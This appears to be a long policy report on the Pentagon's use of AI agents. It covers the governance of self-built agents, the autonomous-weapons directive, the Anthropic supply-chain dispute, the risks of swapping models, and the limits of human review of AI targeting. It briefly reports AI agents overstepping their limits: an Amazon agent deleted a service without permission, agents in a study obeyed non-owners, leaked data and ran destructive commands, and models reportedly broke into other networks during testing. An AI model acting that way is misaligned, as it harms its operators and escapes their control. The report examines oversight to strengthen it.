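Agent Designer has a security authorization, which an official told Breaking Defense shows that it meets "rigorous security controls" for handling the department's information. The authorization helps protect against outsiders, but checking whether the sergeant's agent counts trucks correctly would require testing the agent itself. Even at one hour each, testing 103,000 agents would take about 50 people a full year, and testing half a million would take about 250. Agents would also need retesting after every significant change.

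An intelligence security official who does not work on Agent Network was enthusiastic about letting people build their own agents, but told Defense One in June that tracking each agent's performance is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

Agents may soon have access to more sensitive data. In March, Michael said that Google's agents would come to classified and top-secret networks after the unclassified ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026). On those networks, an agent that gathers everything its user can read could do much more damage if it passed that material to the wrong person.

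There is little public evidence of harm from GenAI.mil's agents so far, but agents elsewhere have reportedly caused problems. Breaking Defense cites an Amazon agent that reportedly tried to upgrade a service by deleting it and starting over. The agent did not need a person's permission, and the outage lasted 13 hours. Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* describes a study by researchers from Harvard, MIT and elsewhere in which agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and ran destructive commands.

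### Registries, permissions and smaller models

The Marine Corps wants to start with a registry of agents. Clark hoped that a hackathon would produce one showing who has which agent and who is using it, and that the Corps could begin using it by the end of the year. He also expected it to reduce the number of agents, presumably because people would find an existing one instead of building another. A registry would help with the sergeant's report, since the next person could at least find out who built the agent. It would be less useful if builders had to register their own agents, because those who ignore other rules would probably ignore that one.

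Logs would help investigators work out what an agent had done, but only if the entries distinguished the agent from its user. If the sergeant's agent opens a medical record under the sergeant's name, the sergeant appears in the log as the person who opened it. Mallory Sword Glenn of Okta, a company that sells identity software, told the same forum that agents often lack unique identities. When one agent starts another, she wants a record of each step that shows which agent acted and which person was behind it.

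Limited permissions would do more to prevent the mistake, since an agent that can read only the vehicle spreadsheet cannot reveal a diagnosis. But someone has to decide what access each agent needs, and people who want a quick tool may grant it access to everything. Will Erb of the software company FileVine argued for setting these boundaries centrally and treating agents as potential bad actors. A sensible default would be read access to files the user selects, with a separate request for anything more.

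Another proposal is to use smaller, specialized models. Stanley wants models sized for each job, mainly because the department lacks computing capacity. EdgeRunner AI, a veteran-founded startup, sells an agent called WarClaw that uses models trained on military tasks and can run offline. Its founder, Tyler Saltsman, says such models give users more control and refuse fewer orders, but he has a commercial interest in the claim and co-wrote the paper that compares refusals.

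Running a model locally helps with governance because a unit can keep the same version until it has tested a new one. But a small local model with access to a sergeant's email can leak it just as a large model can.

These agents would still need testing. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026) proposes qualifying agents for specific tasks, as the military qualifies people. He cites results from the independent evaluator METR, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but twice failed a ten-second task that a much older model had solved. A strong general record is therefore weak evidence that an agent can do a particular job. Nichols runs dozens of agents at home as a hobby, and he argues for his proposal but does not report a trial of it.

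The Pentagon would need people to do this testing. CSET recommends that the CDAO pay for data and evaluation teams at the combatant commands, and that commands pair operators with software engineers, as Transcom did. A small team could not test half a million agents, but it could use the session counts to find the few hundred that people use most and test those, along with any others whose output goes into plans or that can change data.

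## Pentagon rules, company contracts and the Anthropic dispute

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's best-known rule on AI in war, covers weapons. It does not apply to an agent that a supply sergeant uses for reporting, and it probably does not apply to Thunderforge. For software that only informs decisions, some of the clearest limits on use have come from contracts with the companies that supply the language models. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded an end to such limits. Anthropic refused, and the dispute went to federal court.

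### What the directive requires

The current version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) took effect in January 2023. Its main requirement is that weapons be designed to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment ...". CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted in an annotated copy that the Pentagon had kept this phrase unchanged from an earlier version, and called it a centerpiece of the American position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

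The word "appropriate" has no clear definition, as Liang (2026) noted in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The directive permits some weapons that choose and attack targets on their own, so the word cannot require a person to approve every shot.

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets an operator selected, although its software may find, track and prioritize them and determine when to fire. The operator can select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a whole class, such as every tank of one model.

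All these weapons need realistic testing against an enemy that adapts, a legal review, trained operators, and controls that make clear what the system will do and how to switch it off. Three senior officials must generally also approve autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary can waive that review if there is an urgent military need.

### Planning agents, target lists and counter-drone systems

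| System | Does the directive apply? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that drafts and tests war plans, as in Thunderforge | Probably not, because the directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems" | Its testing and review rules do not apply |
| An agent that nominates targets, as Agent Network may do | Only if the agent counts as part of a weapon system | Testing and interface rules, but no senior review as long as an operator selects the target |
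| A counter-drone system whose operator authorizes each shot | Yes, as a semi-autonomous weapon | Testing and interface rules, but no senior review |
| A counter-drone system that fires on its own while an operator supervises | Yes, as an autonomous weapon | Testing and interface rules, but no senior review if it protects a staffed base from a fast or massed drone attack |

It is hard to say whether the directive covers an agent that nominates targets, because that depends on where a weapon system ends, and the directive leaves the definition of "weapon system" to a separate military dictionary. If the agent writes a list that an officer reads at a desk, the Pentagon can easily argue that it is only analysis software. That argument is much weaker if the same platform sends an approved target straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, as Palantir's representatives have described.

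In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande write that people still tend to read the directive as a rule about drones and munitions. They argue that software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and decides when to strike can "select and engage" in exactly the directive's sense. They want the definition to cover any agent that can do this without further human intervention, whether it runs inside a munition or in the software that commands one.

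That would settle the case of a fully automated strike, but it would do less to resolve the case of Agent Network, where an officer's click can count as selecting the target. Bondar and Mande also describe the scope more broadly than their proposed definition does, as any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill", which would include an agent that nominates targets.

The directive also excludes cyber capabilities and unarmed platforms. It therefore does not cover Army Cyber Command's network-defense agents or an agent that redirects a surveillance drone, however autonomously they operate. Other rules still apply to them, including the law of war where force is involved and the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI from 2020. Under those principles, an AI system should have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be tested for them. This standard is sensible for a planning agent but far less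 specific than the directive's rules for weapons.

Pacific Command's rule is simpler. It requires human agency in offensive weapons and allows more latitude in defensive ones. It seems stricter than the directive on offensive weapons, since senior officials could approve an autonomous one under the directive. Its treatment of defensive weapons resembles the exemption for protecting bases.

Bob Stephenson, the command official who described the rule, compared the limits he had in mind to a safeguard that keeps torpedoes from circling back to hit whatever fired them, Defense One reported. The comparison works better for weapons than for the software that supplies their targets, because a torpedo can detect that it has turned around, but there is no equally simple check for whether a building on a target list is still a military site. Stephenson also did not explain what counts as "human agency"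 when an AI agent has already chosen which options a person sees.

### Attempts to change the rule in 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year after that. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for systems that respect the chain of command but does not specify how the definitions should change. As of early December, no revised directive appears to be public.

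Committees in both houses of Congress took up the subject the same month in their drafts of the annual defense bill. The House committee's draft would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change", which supports the view that the directive does not currently cover planning agents.

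The Senate committee's draft is more detailed. Liang reports that it would require:

- supervision by human operators, with a way to intervene or stop the system;
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control;
- records of the data and logic behind target selection;
- a central collection of reports on failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

The records would probably do the most to improve oversight of agents. After a bad strike, investigators could see which report led an agent to propose a target, instead of relying on officers' memories. The draft would also ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not using it to choose nuclear targets, which Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to prohibit.

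Neither draft opposes military AI. The Senate committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and the House version leaves more to the Pentagon's judgment. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reported that a separate bipartisan bill proposed in July would also put human oversight of AI weapons into federal law. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December.

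Directive 3000.09 is a policy, not a statute, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without Congress. Secretary Hegseth's January 2026 strategy created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive "non-statutory requirements", and listed testing among the possible barriers to remove. It is uncertain whether the board could waive parts of the directive, because under the directive only the Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review it requires.

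### From the July 2025 contracts to "any lawful use"

The Pentagon's July 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI covered advice as well as software. They called for the companies to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" so that the department could avoid "strategic surprise" from the next generation of models. The Intercept reported these passages, and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, republished them.

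The quoted passages concern the dangers of future models and features but set no limits on what an agent may read, change or decide.

Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist, objects that a company has a conflict of interest when it assesses the risks of its own product. She doubts that the companies should help design the safeguards, citing disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' networks during testing. Her point about incentives is sound, but a laboratory often knows about a new model's faults months before outsiders can try it, so the Pentagon would miss useful information by not asking. The forecasts would be more useful if independent testers also examined the models.

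The January strategy changed what the Pentagon wanted from such contracts. It directed the Department of War to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by July 8, 2026. In the same memo, Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", that is, of models not quite doing what people intend.

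An "any lawful use" clause excludes some uses, such as deliberate attacks on civilians, which the law of war forbids whatever the contract allows. But no federal statute appears to set a general requirement for human control of AI weapons, which is why members of Congress were trying to write one. The Pentagon's directive is the main restraint on that question, and a use that breaks the directive does not necessarily break the law. A supplier that accepts the clause is therefore trusting the Pentagon to follow its own policy. LawAI, a legal research institute, lists what these provisions allow, and who decides, among the main open questions in the debate.

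### The dispute over Claude

Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept two contract prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the appeals court's opinion as summarized in Bot Mutiny's blog post *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Axios reported that the military's use of AI in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, had also strained relations early in the year.

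On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused on February 26. Around the time the deadline passed, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's tools.

On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that the use of Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". Anthropic received the notice by email the next day. On March 6, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. The war with Iran was then a week old, and staff had been using Claude in Maven to help with targeting. The department can cite this overlap to show how dependent the military had become on one company, while Anthropic can argue that a department that feared immediate harm from Claude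 would hardly have allowed six months to remove it.

The case split into two because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. Anthropic sued on March 9, and Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court for Northern California granted the company a preliminary injunction on March 26. In August, the California court found that the designation it was reviewing was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

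The other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged it in the federal appeals court in Washington and lost, two to one, on September 25. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk of the kind the act covers, whether the department or a contractor used it. The law firm reports that the judges accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a risk. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the company was weighing its options.

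On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives Secretary Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive". It also argued that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company also warned that the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

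In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast. No decision on the request appears to be public as of early December, so the designation under the 2018 act still stands.

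### Should a supplier limit lawful use?

The Pentagon's best argument is that officers who use force answer to elected leaders, courts and Congress, while a company's managers answer mainly to its owners. If every supplier banned certain uses of its models, a commander might have to find out which model each tool used and how its maker interpreted words like "autonomous". Agents would make this harder, since one workflow can use several companies' models for different steps.

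Under the directive's definition, a gun that shoots down incoming drones while a sailor supervises it is an autonomous weapon. Anthropic and the Navy might disagree in good faith about whether the company's ban on "lethal autonomous warfare" would cover an agent that warns the gun's crew. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that the directive's definitions had become part of the dispute by February.

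Anthropic has a good argument that "lawful" is a weak limit. Where Congress has not acted, the Pentagon largely decides for itself what is permitted, and it can change its mind after signing a contract. A supplier is also better placed than most customers to know how often its model fails, and may reasonably refuse to sell it for a job where a failure kills people. A buyer who dislikes the terms can go to a competitor, and the Pentagon had that option because xAI had agreed, four days before Anthropic's deadline, to provide Grok for classified systems.

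The Pentagon has a much stronger case against a company's power to interfere with a system already in use than against a restriction that both sides sign in advance. A headquarters in the middle of a war cannot risk a supplier switching off or quietly altering its planning software, even for good reasons. If a ban is written into the contract, the Pentagon knows about it from the start and can refuse to sign.

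Besides ending a purchase, the supply-chain label affects contractors that want to use Claude in the department's systems. That may be justified if the danger is interference, but it is hard to justify as a response to two written restrictions alone.

Trump's June order requires agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or "materially modify" a system that forces depend on. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct inconsistent with the order's policies, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. CFR, the Council on Foreign Relations, writes that many saw this as a response to Anthropic, and describes the target as companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology. There is some doubt about whether the order covers written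 restrictions on use, because it forbids companies to have the capability "to prevent use", and a written restriction does not physically prevent use.

### The limits on OpenAI's and Google's models

The Pentagon turned to OpenAI after the dispute, Just Security notes. Under one limit in their agreement, OpenAI's models were reportedly to stay in the cloud and out of "edge systems" such as drones. That limit would not keep a model away from targeting, because target lists are produced on servers.

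In its July 2026 principles, OpenAI also addresses purpose, promising heightened scrutiny for critical targeting functions. Unlike Anthropic's contractual bans, these are the company's own commitments, and they leave OpenAI free to approve a use after scrutinizing it.

The security authorization for Google's agents on GenAI.mil limits the data users can give them. The portal handles sensitive but unclassified information, so an officer may not feed it secret intelligence. The limit doesn't cover the purpose of a request, however, so an officer could use unclassified material to have it draft a staff estimate for an attack. The limit is also temporary, since the Pentagon plans to bring Google's agents to classified networks.

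| | Anthropic, before the dispute | OpenAI | Google on GenAI.mil |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the limit concerns | Purpose | Location, plus company principles on purpose | Sensitivity of the data |
| Example of something it would block | Autonomous lethal warfare | A model running aboard a drone | Secret intelligence in a prompt |
| Example of something it would allow | Summarizing intelligence for a targeting staff | Ranking targets at a headquarters, if OpenAI approves | Drafting an unclassified plan |

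OpenAI's cloud limit could also conflict with the June order. If OpenAI or its partner controls the servers, it can cut off access to the model, and the order requires agencies to eliminate that capability. A government-controlled cloud might satisfy both the limit and the order if OpenAI could not shut down the model remotely.

### Changing the model under an agent

The ban affected Pacific Command within days. The command had built AI into the work of its whole headquarters more than a year earlier. At a conference in Honolulu, Stephenson asked what happens to a command that relies on one model when "all of a sudden that model isn't available to you".

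He had started thinking about the problem in September 2025, when the command began planning to become "model-neutral", meaning its software could run on any supplier's model. "Now we're just going faster," he said. He did not name a replacement for Claude or describe how the command would test one.

Such testing is necessary because an agent's behavior depends on its instructions, tools, permissions and alert settings as well as its model. Staff adjust these until they work well with a particular model, and a replacement model may respond differently to the same setup.

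A ship with 900 tons of fuel would finish a 1,400-nautical-mile trip at 20 knots 60 tons below its 400-ton reserve, so the plan failed the agent's check. If the database gives the distance only as "1,400 miles", the old model treats it as nautical miles, but the new one treats it as ordinary miles and converts it to about 1,217 nautical miles. The new model then calculates that the ship will burn 487 tons and have 413 left. The plan passes, even though the agent's instructions have not changed and the ship will still arrive 60 tons below its reserve.

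A general accuracy score might not reveal the problem. Suppose the old and new models each answer 190 of 200 test questions correctly. If the new model gets a different ten wrong, the staff will keep looking for the old model's errors and miss the new ones. Small differences in accuracy can also compound across linked tools like the Air Force's. Over ten steps with independent errors, a drop from 99 to 98 percent accuracy per step lowers the chance of a fully correct result from about 90 percent to about 82 percent.

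A new model can also score incoming reports slightly higher than the old one, which would flood an officer with alerts even with the same alert threshold. It may refuse requests that the old model accepted, or omit a setting when it calls a simulator.

A command could check for many of these problems by keeping a few hundred past questions with verified answers, running both models on them and examining every answer that changed. It would keep using the old model until the new one passed. A sudden ban makes that impossible, so the command should save the old model's answers while it still has access.

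The 2023 directive already includes a version of this rule for weapons. After initial operational testing, further changes to a system must go through appropriate tests to ensure that they have not weakened critical safety features. This requirement would have applied if OpenAI's models had been added to a fielded counter-drone weapon. It does not apply to a planning agent outside the directive, although a headquarters could adopt the same practice voluntarily.

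In the January strategy, by contrast, Hegseth wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release and made this a "primary procurement criterion". A command with ten workflows and four approved models has 40 combinations to test, and every new release adds ten more. Being model-neutral protects a headquarters if it loses a supplier, but requires more testing.

Trump's June order could help commands handle model changes, although it was probably written to prevent sabotage and shutdowns. If a company may not materially modify a system without the government's approval, it cannot replace the model under a planning agent without warning. A command that had kept its old questions could run them on the new model before the switch.

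## How much human approval and outside oversight can check

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or one every 86 seconds. If a team of 20, the size of the targeting cell in the Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises, had handled them all and worked the full 24 hours, it would have had about 29 person-minutes per target. That time would have to cover all the work on a target, including confirming what it was, estimating the danger to civilians, getting a legal opinion, choosing a weapon and assessing the damage afterward.

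This may sound like proof that nobody could have reviewed the targets properly, but it isn't. The 86 seconds is the average gap between strikes, not the time anyone spent on one. Fifty reviewers working in parallel could each spend 72 minutes on a target, and as a group they would still finish one every 86 seconds. The number of people who worked on targets during the war does not appear to be public. Many of the first day's targets also probably came from lists that people had built up over years. Someone might have spent two days on a radar site in 2024 and ten minutes confirming it in February 2026. (The ten minutes help only if they include a look at recent intelligence.)

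GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) reports that the 18th Airborne Corps, which ran Scarlet Dragon, had a targeting team that processed 55 targets a day in support of an operation. Officials believed that advanced AI could raise this to 5,000 a day.

| Targets a day | Source of the rate | Average gap | Working time per target, 20 people | Working time per target, 200 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
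| 55 | 18th Airborne Corps, during an operation | 26 minutes | 8.7 hours | 87 hours |
| 320 | Iran, after the first days | 4.5 minutes | 90 minutes | 15 hours |
| 1,000 | Iran, first day | 86 seconds | 29 minutes | 4.8 hours |
| 5,000 | What the corps' officials thought possible | 17 seconds | 6 minutes | 58 minutes |

The number of staff therefore matters as much as the pace. To find out how carefully people reviewed the targets in Iran, an outsider would need to know:

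- how many targets people had approved before the war, and when someone last checked each one against new intelligence;
- how many people could reject a target, and how long each of them had its file open;
- how often they opened the underlying images and reports instead of relying on a summary;
- how many proposed targets they rejected, and how many of the approved ones turned out to be wrong.

A low rejection rate could mean good proposals or careless reviewers, so interpreting it also requires the error rate. The Pentagon does not appear to have published either figure.

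Researchers dispute press reports of how long operators spent reviewing targets in Gaza. A reader's comment on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes an Israeli study, which cites reports that operators approved targets from Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin write in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that the early reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, that choice may matter more than review time. A commander who accepts 90 percent confidence expects about one in ten proposed targets to be wrong before anyone reviews them.

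### What a reviewer can verify

Even a long review might miss errors. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argues that having a human in the loop "is not always a meaningful mitigation". When a model bases a conclusion on thousands of data points, she says, a person could not realistically go through them all to check whether the conclusion is wrong. If a recommendation rested on 4,000 reports and images, looking at each for five seconds would take about five and a half hours.

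Khlaaf's argument is strongest when software combines many weak signs into one conclusion. Suppose it gives a building a score of 0.9 as a militia headquarters because of phone traffic, visiting vehicles and the tone of local social media posts. A reviewer can check a dozen of these items, find them all accurate, and still not know whether 0.9 is the right score. She is especially concerned about sentiment analysis, in which software estimates the attitude behind a text, because people would struggle to judge that attitude themselves.

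The argument is weaker when a reviewer can check the software's result at a glance. Software may have searched 100,000 images to find a missile launcher, but the reviewer needs only one sharp, recent image to see whether the launcher is there. This check catches false detections but not launchers that the software missed.

Some supporters of military AI share part of Khlaaf's concern. Jesse Crifasi, a retired Army targeting officer, wrote for the Modern War Institute that AI could save targeting staffs time and mental effort. But he considers methods that cannot explain their results "a liability rather than an asset", because commanders are legally responsible for ensuring that a strike is necessary and proportionate.

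The main reply to Khlaaf is that software gives people more time to judge. CSIS reports Drew Cukor's rough estimate that analysts once spent 97 percent of their time gathering data. Readers can use that estimate to work out when the reply is right.

Central Command told GAO that the number of targets it could identify and act on in a day had risen tenfold. Suppose 20 people could once handle 100 targets a day, spending 288 minutes of working time on each, about 279 on gathering data and 9 on analysis. At 1,000 targets a day, the same 20 people would have 29 minutes per target. If software cut the gathering to less than 20 minutes, they would have more time to analyze each target than before. At 5,000 targets a day, they would have fewer than six minutes per target, less than the old analysis took, even if software did all the gathering.

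Review therefore improves only if commanders use the time they save to examine targets more carefully rather than to strike more of them. Military leaders usually emphasize speed. Adm. Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, wrote on X during the war that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and that AI tools can reduce work that took hours, or even days, to seconds, in a post that CSET quotes. In a list of lessons from research on AI in targeting, Crifasi calls time the most compelling measure of performance, but a headquarters that measures only time could make its review worse without noticing.

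### Experiments on accepting and correcting AI advice

Kahn and colleagues studied how well future officers resist bad advice. In May 2025, 236 US Army cadets at West Point took part in an online experiment. Each cadet saw ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to identify each plane as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, the cadet then received a recommendation, described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change the answer. The recommendations were right or wrong at random. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from an earlier survey in nine countries.

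In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to get the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. When the AI was wrong, its advice misled cadets an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and experience with AI.

Both groups also failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which Kahn and colleagues call algorithm aversion. That figure probably overstates how much people distrusted the AI. Only about half of the advice was correct, so if the 45 percent is a share of all trials, people would have rejected about nine in ten correct recommendations. More likely, the count includes people who already had the right answer and so had no reason to change it. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot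 distinguish distrust from confidence in a first answer.

The results are encouraging, but they may not carry over to a targeting staff. Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Their task also differed from targeting in several ways:

- The cadets gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. In the Pentagon's demonstrations of Maven, the software has already drawn a box around an object when the analyst first looks at it.
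- The AI was wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more errors of this kind with software that was consistently accurate. As a targeting system improves, its users may become less likely to notice its rare mistakes.
- The cadets always had a plane to identify, so the experiment could not measure what people miss when software fails to alert them.

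A headquarters could easily ask reviewers what they see in an image before showing them the software's label. This would take longer, but the headquarters could reserve it for strikes near civilians.

For the study *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky created a more realistic setting by building a replica of a military targeting system. They ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky reports in a Carnegie Endowment essay, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The difference was greatest when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no sign of automation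 bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

These participants were much closer than the cadets to the people who approve real strikes. But reluctance to approve a strike does not necessarily show good judgment, since a reviewer who distrusts all software will reject its correct recommendations too. The extra detail may have helped people understand the recommendations, or it may just have made the recommendations more persuasive. Participants in an experiment also don't face the pressure of a commander waiting for the next hundred targets, which is the kind of pressure CNN's sources described before the Minab strike.

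Earlier experiments had mixed results. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports two experiments in which random advice from a robot lowered people's accuracy in identifying simulated threats by about 20 percent. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, an Australian study by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, asked people whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with and without AI labels on the screen. The labels made no significant difference in simple scenes, where people felt confident in what they saw. One explanation that fits most of these results is that people resist bad advice best when they can see the answer for themselves. That would support Khlaaf's concern about conclusions drawn from thousands of inputs, which people cannot check by looking.

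A second reviewer helps if the two reviewers make different mistakes. If a wrong recommendation misleads each of them 8.3 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, it misleads both about 0.7 percent of the time. The second review may add almost nothing if both reviewers rely on the same summary or the same outdated database entry.

Shereshevsky worries more that careful review of each target would not limit the total destruction. The law of war permits armies to attack lawful targets but does not require them to, and armies have often held back partly because they could not find or strike more targets. In his illustration, a traditional process finds 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system finds 50 a day, all of which could pass an honest legal review.

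Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, another law scholar, suggest stricter rules for strikes that use such software. The law could presume a strike illegal if the harm to civilians exceeded a fixed threshold, or allow these strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky concedes that "high-value" would be hard to define, and that an enemy might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians. He also says that this argument is theoretical, and that states without the software might still attack as many targets as their staffs could find.

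### The Pentagon's test office

In the West Point experiment, cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested (8.5 percent of trials) than when it was described as still undergoing testing (4.6 percent). The description made almost no difference to the public's answers. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible as long as the tests have actually been done.

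The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation is the Pentagon's independent authority on weapons testing. It oversees tests of whether systems work as they should before troops receive them. In May 2025 Secretary Hegseth ordered a large cut in its staff, to at most 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that affected the department's ability to get the best systems to troops quickly, according to *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*.

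The office had 89 authorized civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Its team for cyber assessments, which matter a great deal for networked software, fell from ten positions to five and then recovered to nine. The office also reduced the number of programs it oversees from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. Even so, it had almost four programs for each civilian position in January, compared with about three before the staff cuts.

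Staff who assess individual programs told GAO that they had taken on more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They said this raised the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

Robert Behler, who led the office during the first Trump administration, predicted that the cuts would keep it from meeting its obligations to Congress, CBS News reported. At least one case supports his prediction. Congress asked the office to report on how the reorganization had affected testing, but the office missed the deadline and still had not submitted the report in May 2026, according to Military Times.

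The office also covers few of the programs on the "middle tier" pathway, which skips some of the usual steps to get new equipment into the field faster. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office's list included only 15 of roughly 110 active programs on this pathway in February 2026. The office's staff told GAO they were concerned that the services could use the pathway to avoid certain tests.

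None of this proves that AI agents have received less testing. The office oversees weapon programs, so it probably would never have examined an agent that a supply sergeant built on GenAI.mil, and it might not examine a prototype such as Thunderforge. The cuts matter more for systems that become permanent programs, as Maven is meant to, because by then Congress and commanders need an independent account of how well those systems work.

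Software that changes every few weeks also needs repeated testing. In a separate review, GAO made 13 recommendations on the Pentagon's testing policies, including involving testers in planning a purchase, testing in repeated rounds and getting continuous feedback from users. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

The department's promises about testing agents, such as the one for Agent Network, are general. Directive 3000.09 has more specific rules, but they cover only weapons. The Air Force has published a few accuracy figures from DASH, but hardly any other results are public. No comparable figures appear to be available for Maven's target recommendations or for Agent Network.

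The Brennan Center questions whether the Pentagon can get the data it needs to monitor the AI systems it uses, because companies own many of them. The center also reports that the department has sharply cut its work on assessing the risk of harm to civilians, which could have provided a separate check on targeting software.

### GAO on joint command and control

Maven supports Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's effort since 2019 to connect its forces. The Pentagon requested more than $1.4 billion for this effort in fiscal 2025. In April 2025, GAO reported that the department still had no framework for guiding these investments or tracking progress. Officials at several combatant commands could not explain how their projects contributed to the effort.

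About every three months, the CDAO brings staff together to experiment with new ways of combining data on live networks, and it had held 12 of these events by the time of the audit. In one case, it joined two large data systems so that planners could see at once whether a course of action would run into supply problems. Planners had previously combined this information by hand in documents and slides. But GAO found that the organizations running such experiments had not shared their lessons widely, so one headquarters could spend time on a problem that another had already solved.

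Most of the results that GAO lists come from the officials whose organizations achieved them. Besides Central Command's tenfold rise in targets, the 18th Airborne Corps reported 62 software updates in ten months, for a "600 percent improvement in software efficiency". It is hard to know what that means for a person reviewing a target. Like the public figures on Maven, these do not show how often the software or its users were right. (GAO notes that there are other positive examples, which are classified.)

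The lack of a framework also makes agents harder to judge. A Pentagon requirements document from October 2024 lists 12 functions for the connected systems, including one to "generate relevant courses of action and select optimal courses". To test an agent against that requirement, someone first has to define "optimal". A staff might mean the fastest option, the one with the fewest expected casualties, or the one that leaves the most room to back down. An agent that does well by one standard could do badly by another.

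Officials from several organizations also told GAO they worried about being locked in to one supplier, because the CDAO relied on a single contractor's AI software in its experiments. Lock-in weakens oversight because a customer who cannot easily switch suppliers has less power to demand test data.

GAO made three recommendations: build the framework, share the lessons, and identify and address the main obstacles. The department agreed with two and partly with the one on the framework, saying that an existing management process would provide the necessary information as it matured. As of July 2026, GAO still listed all three as open.

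### Who runs Maven

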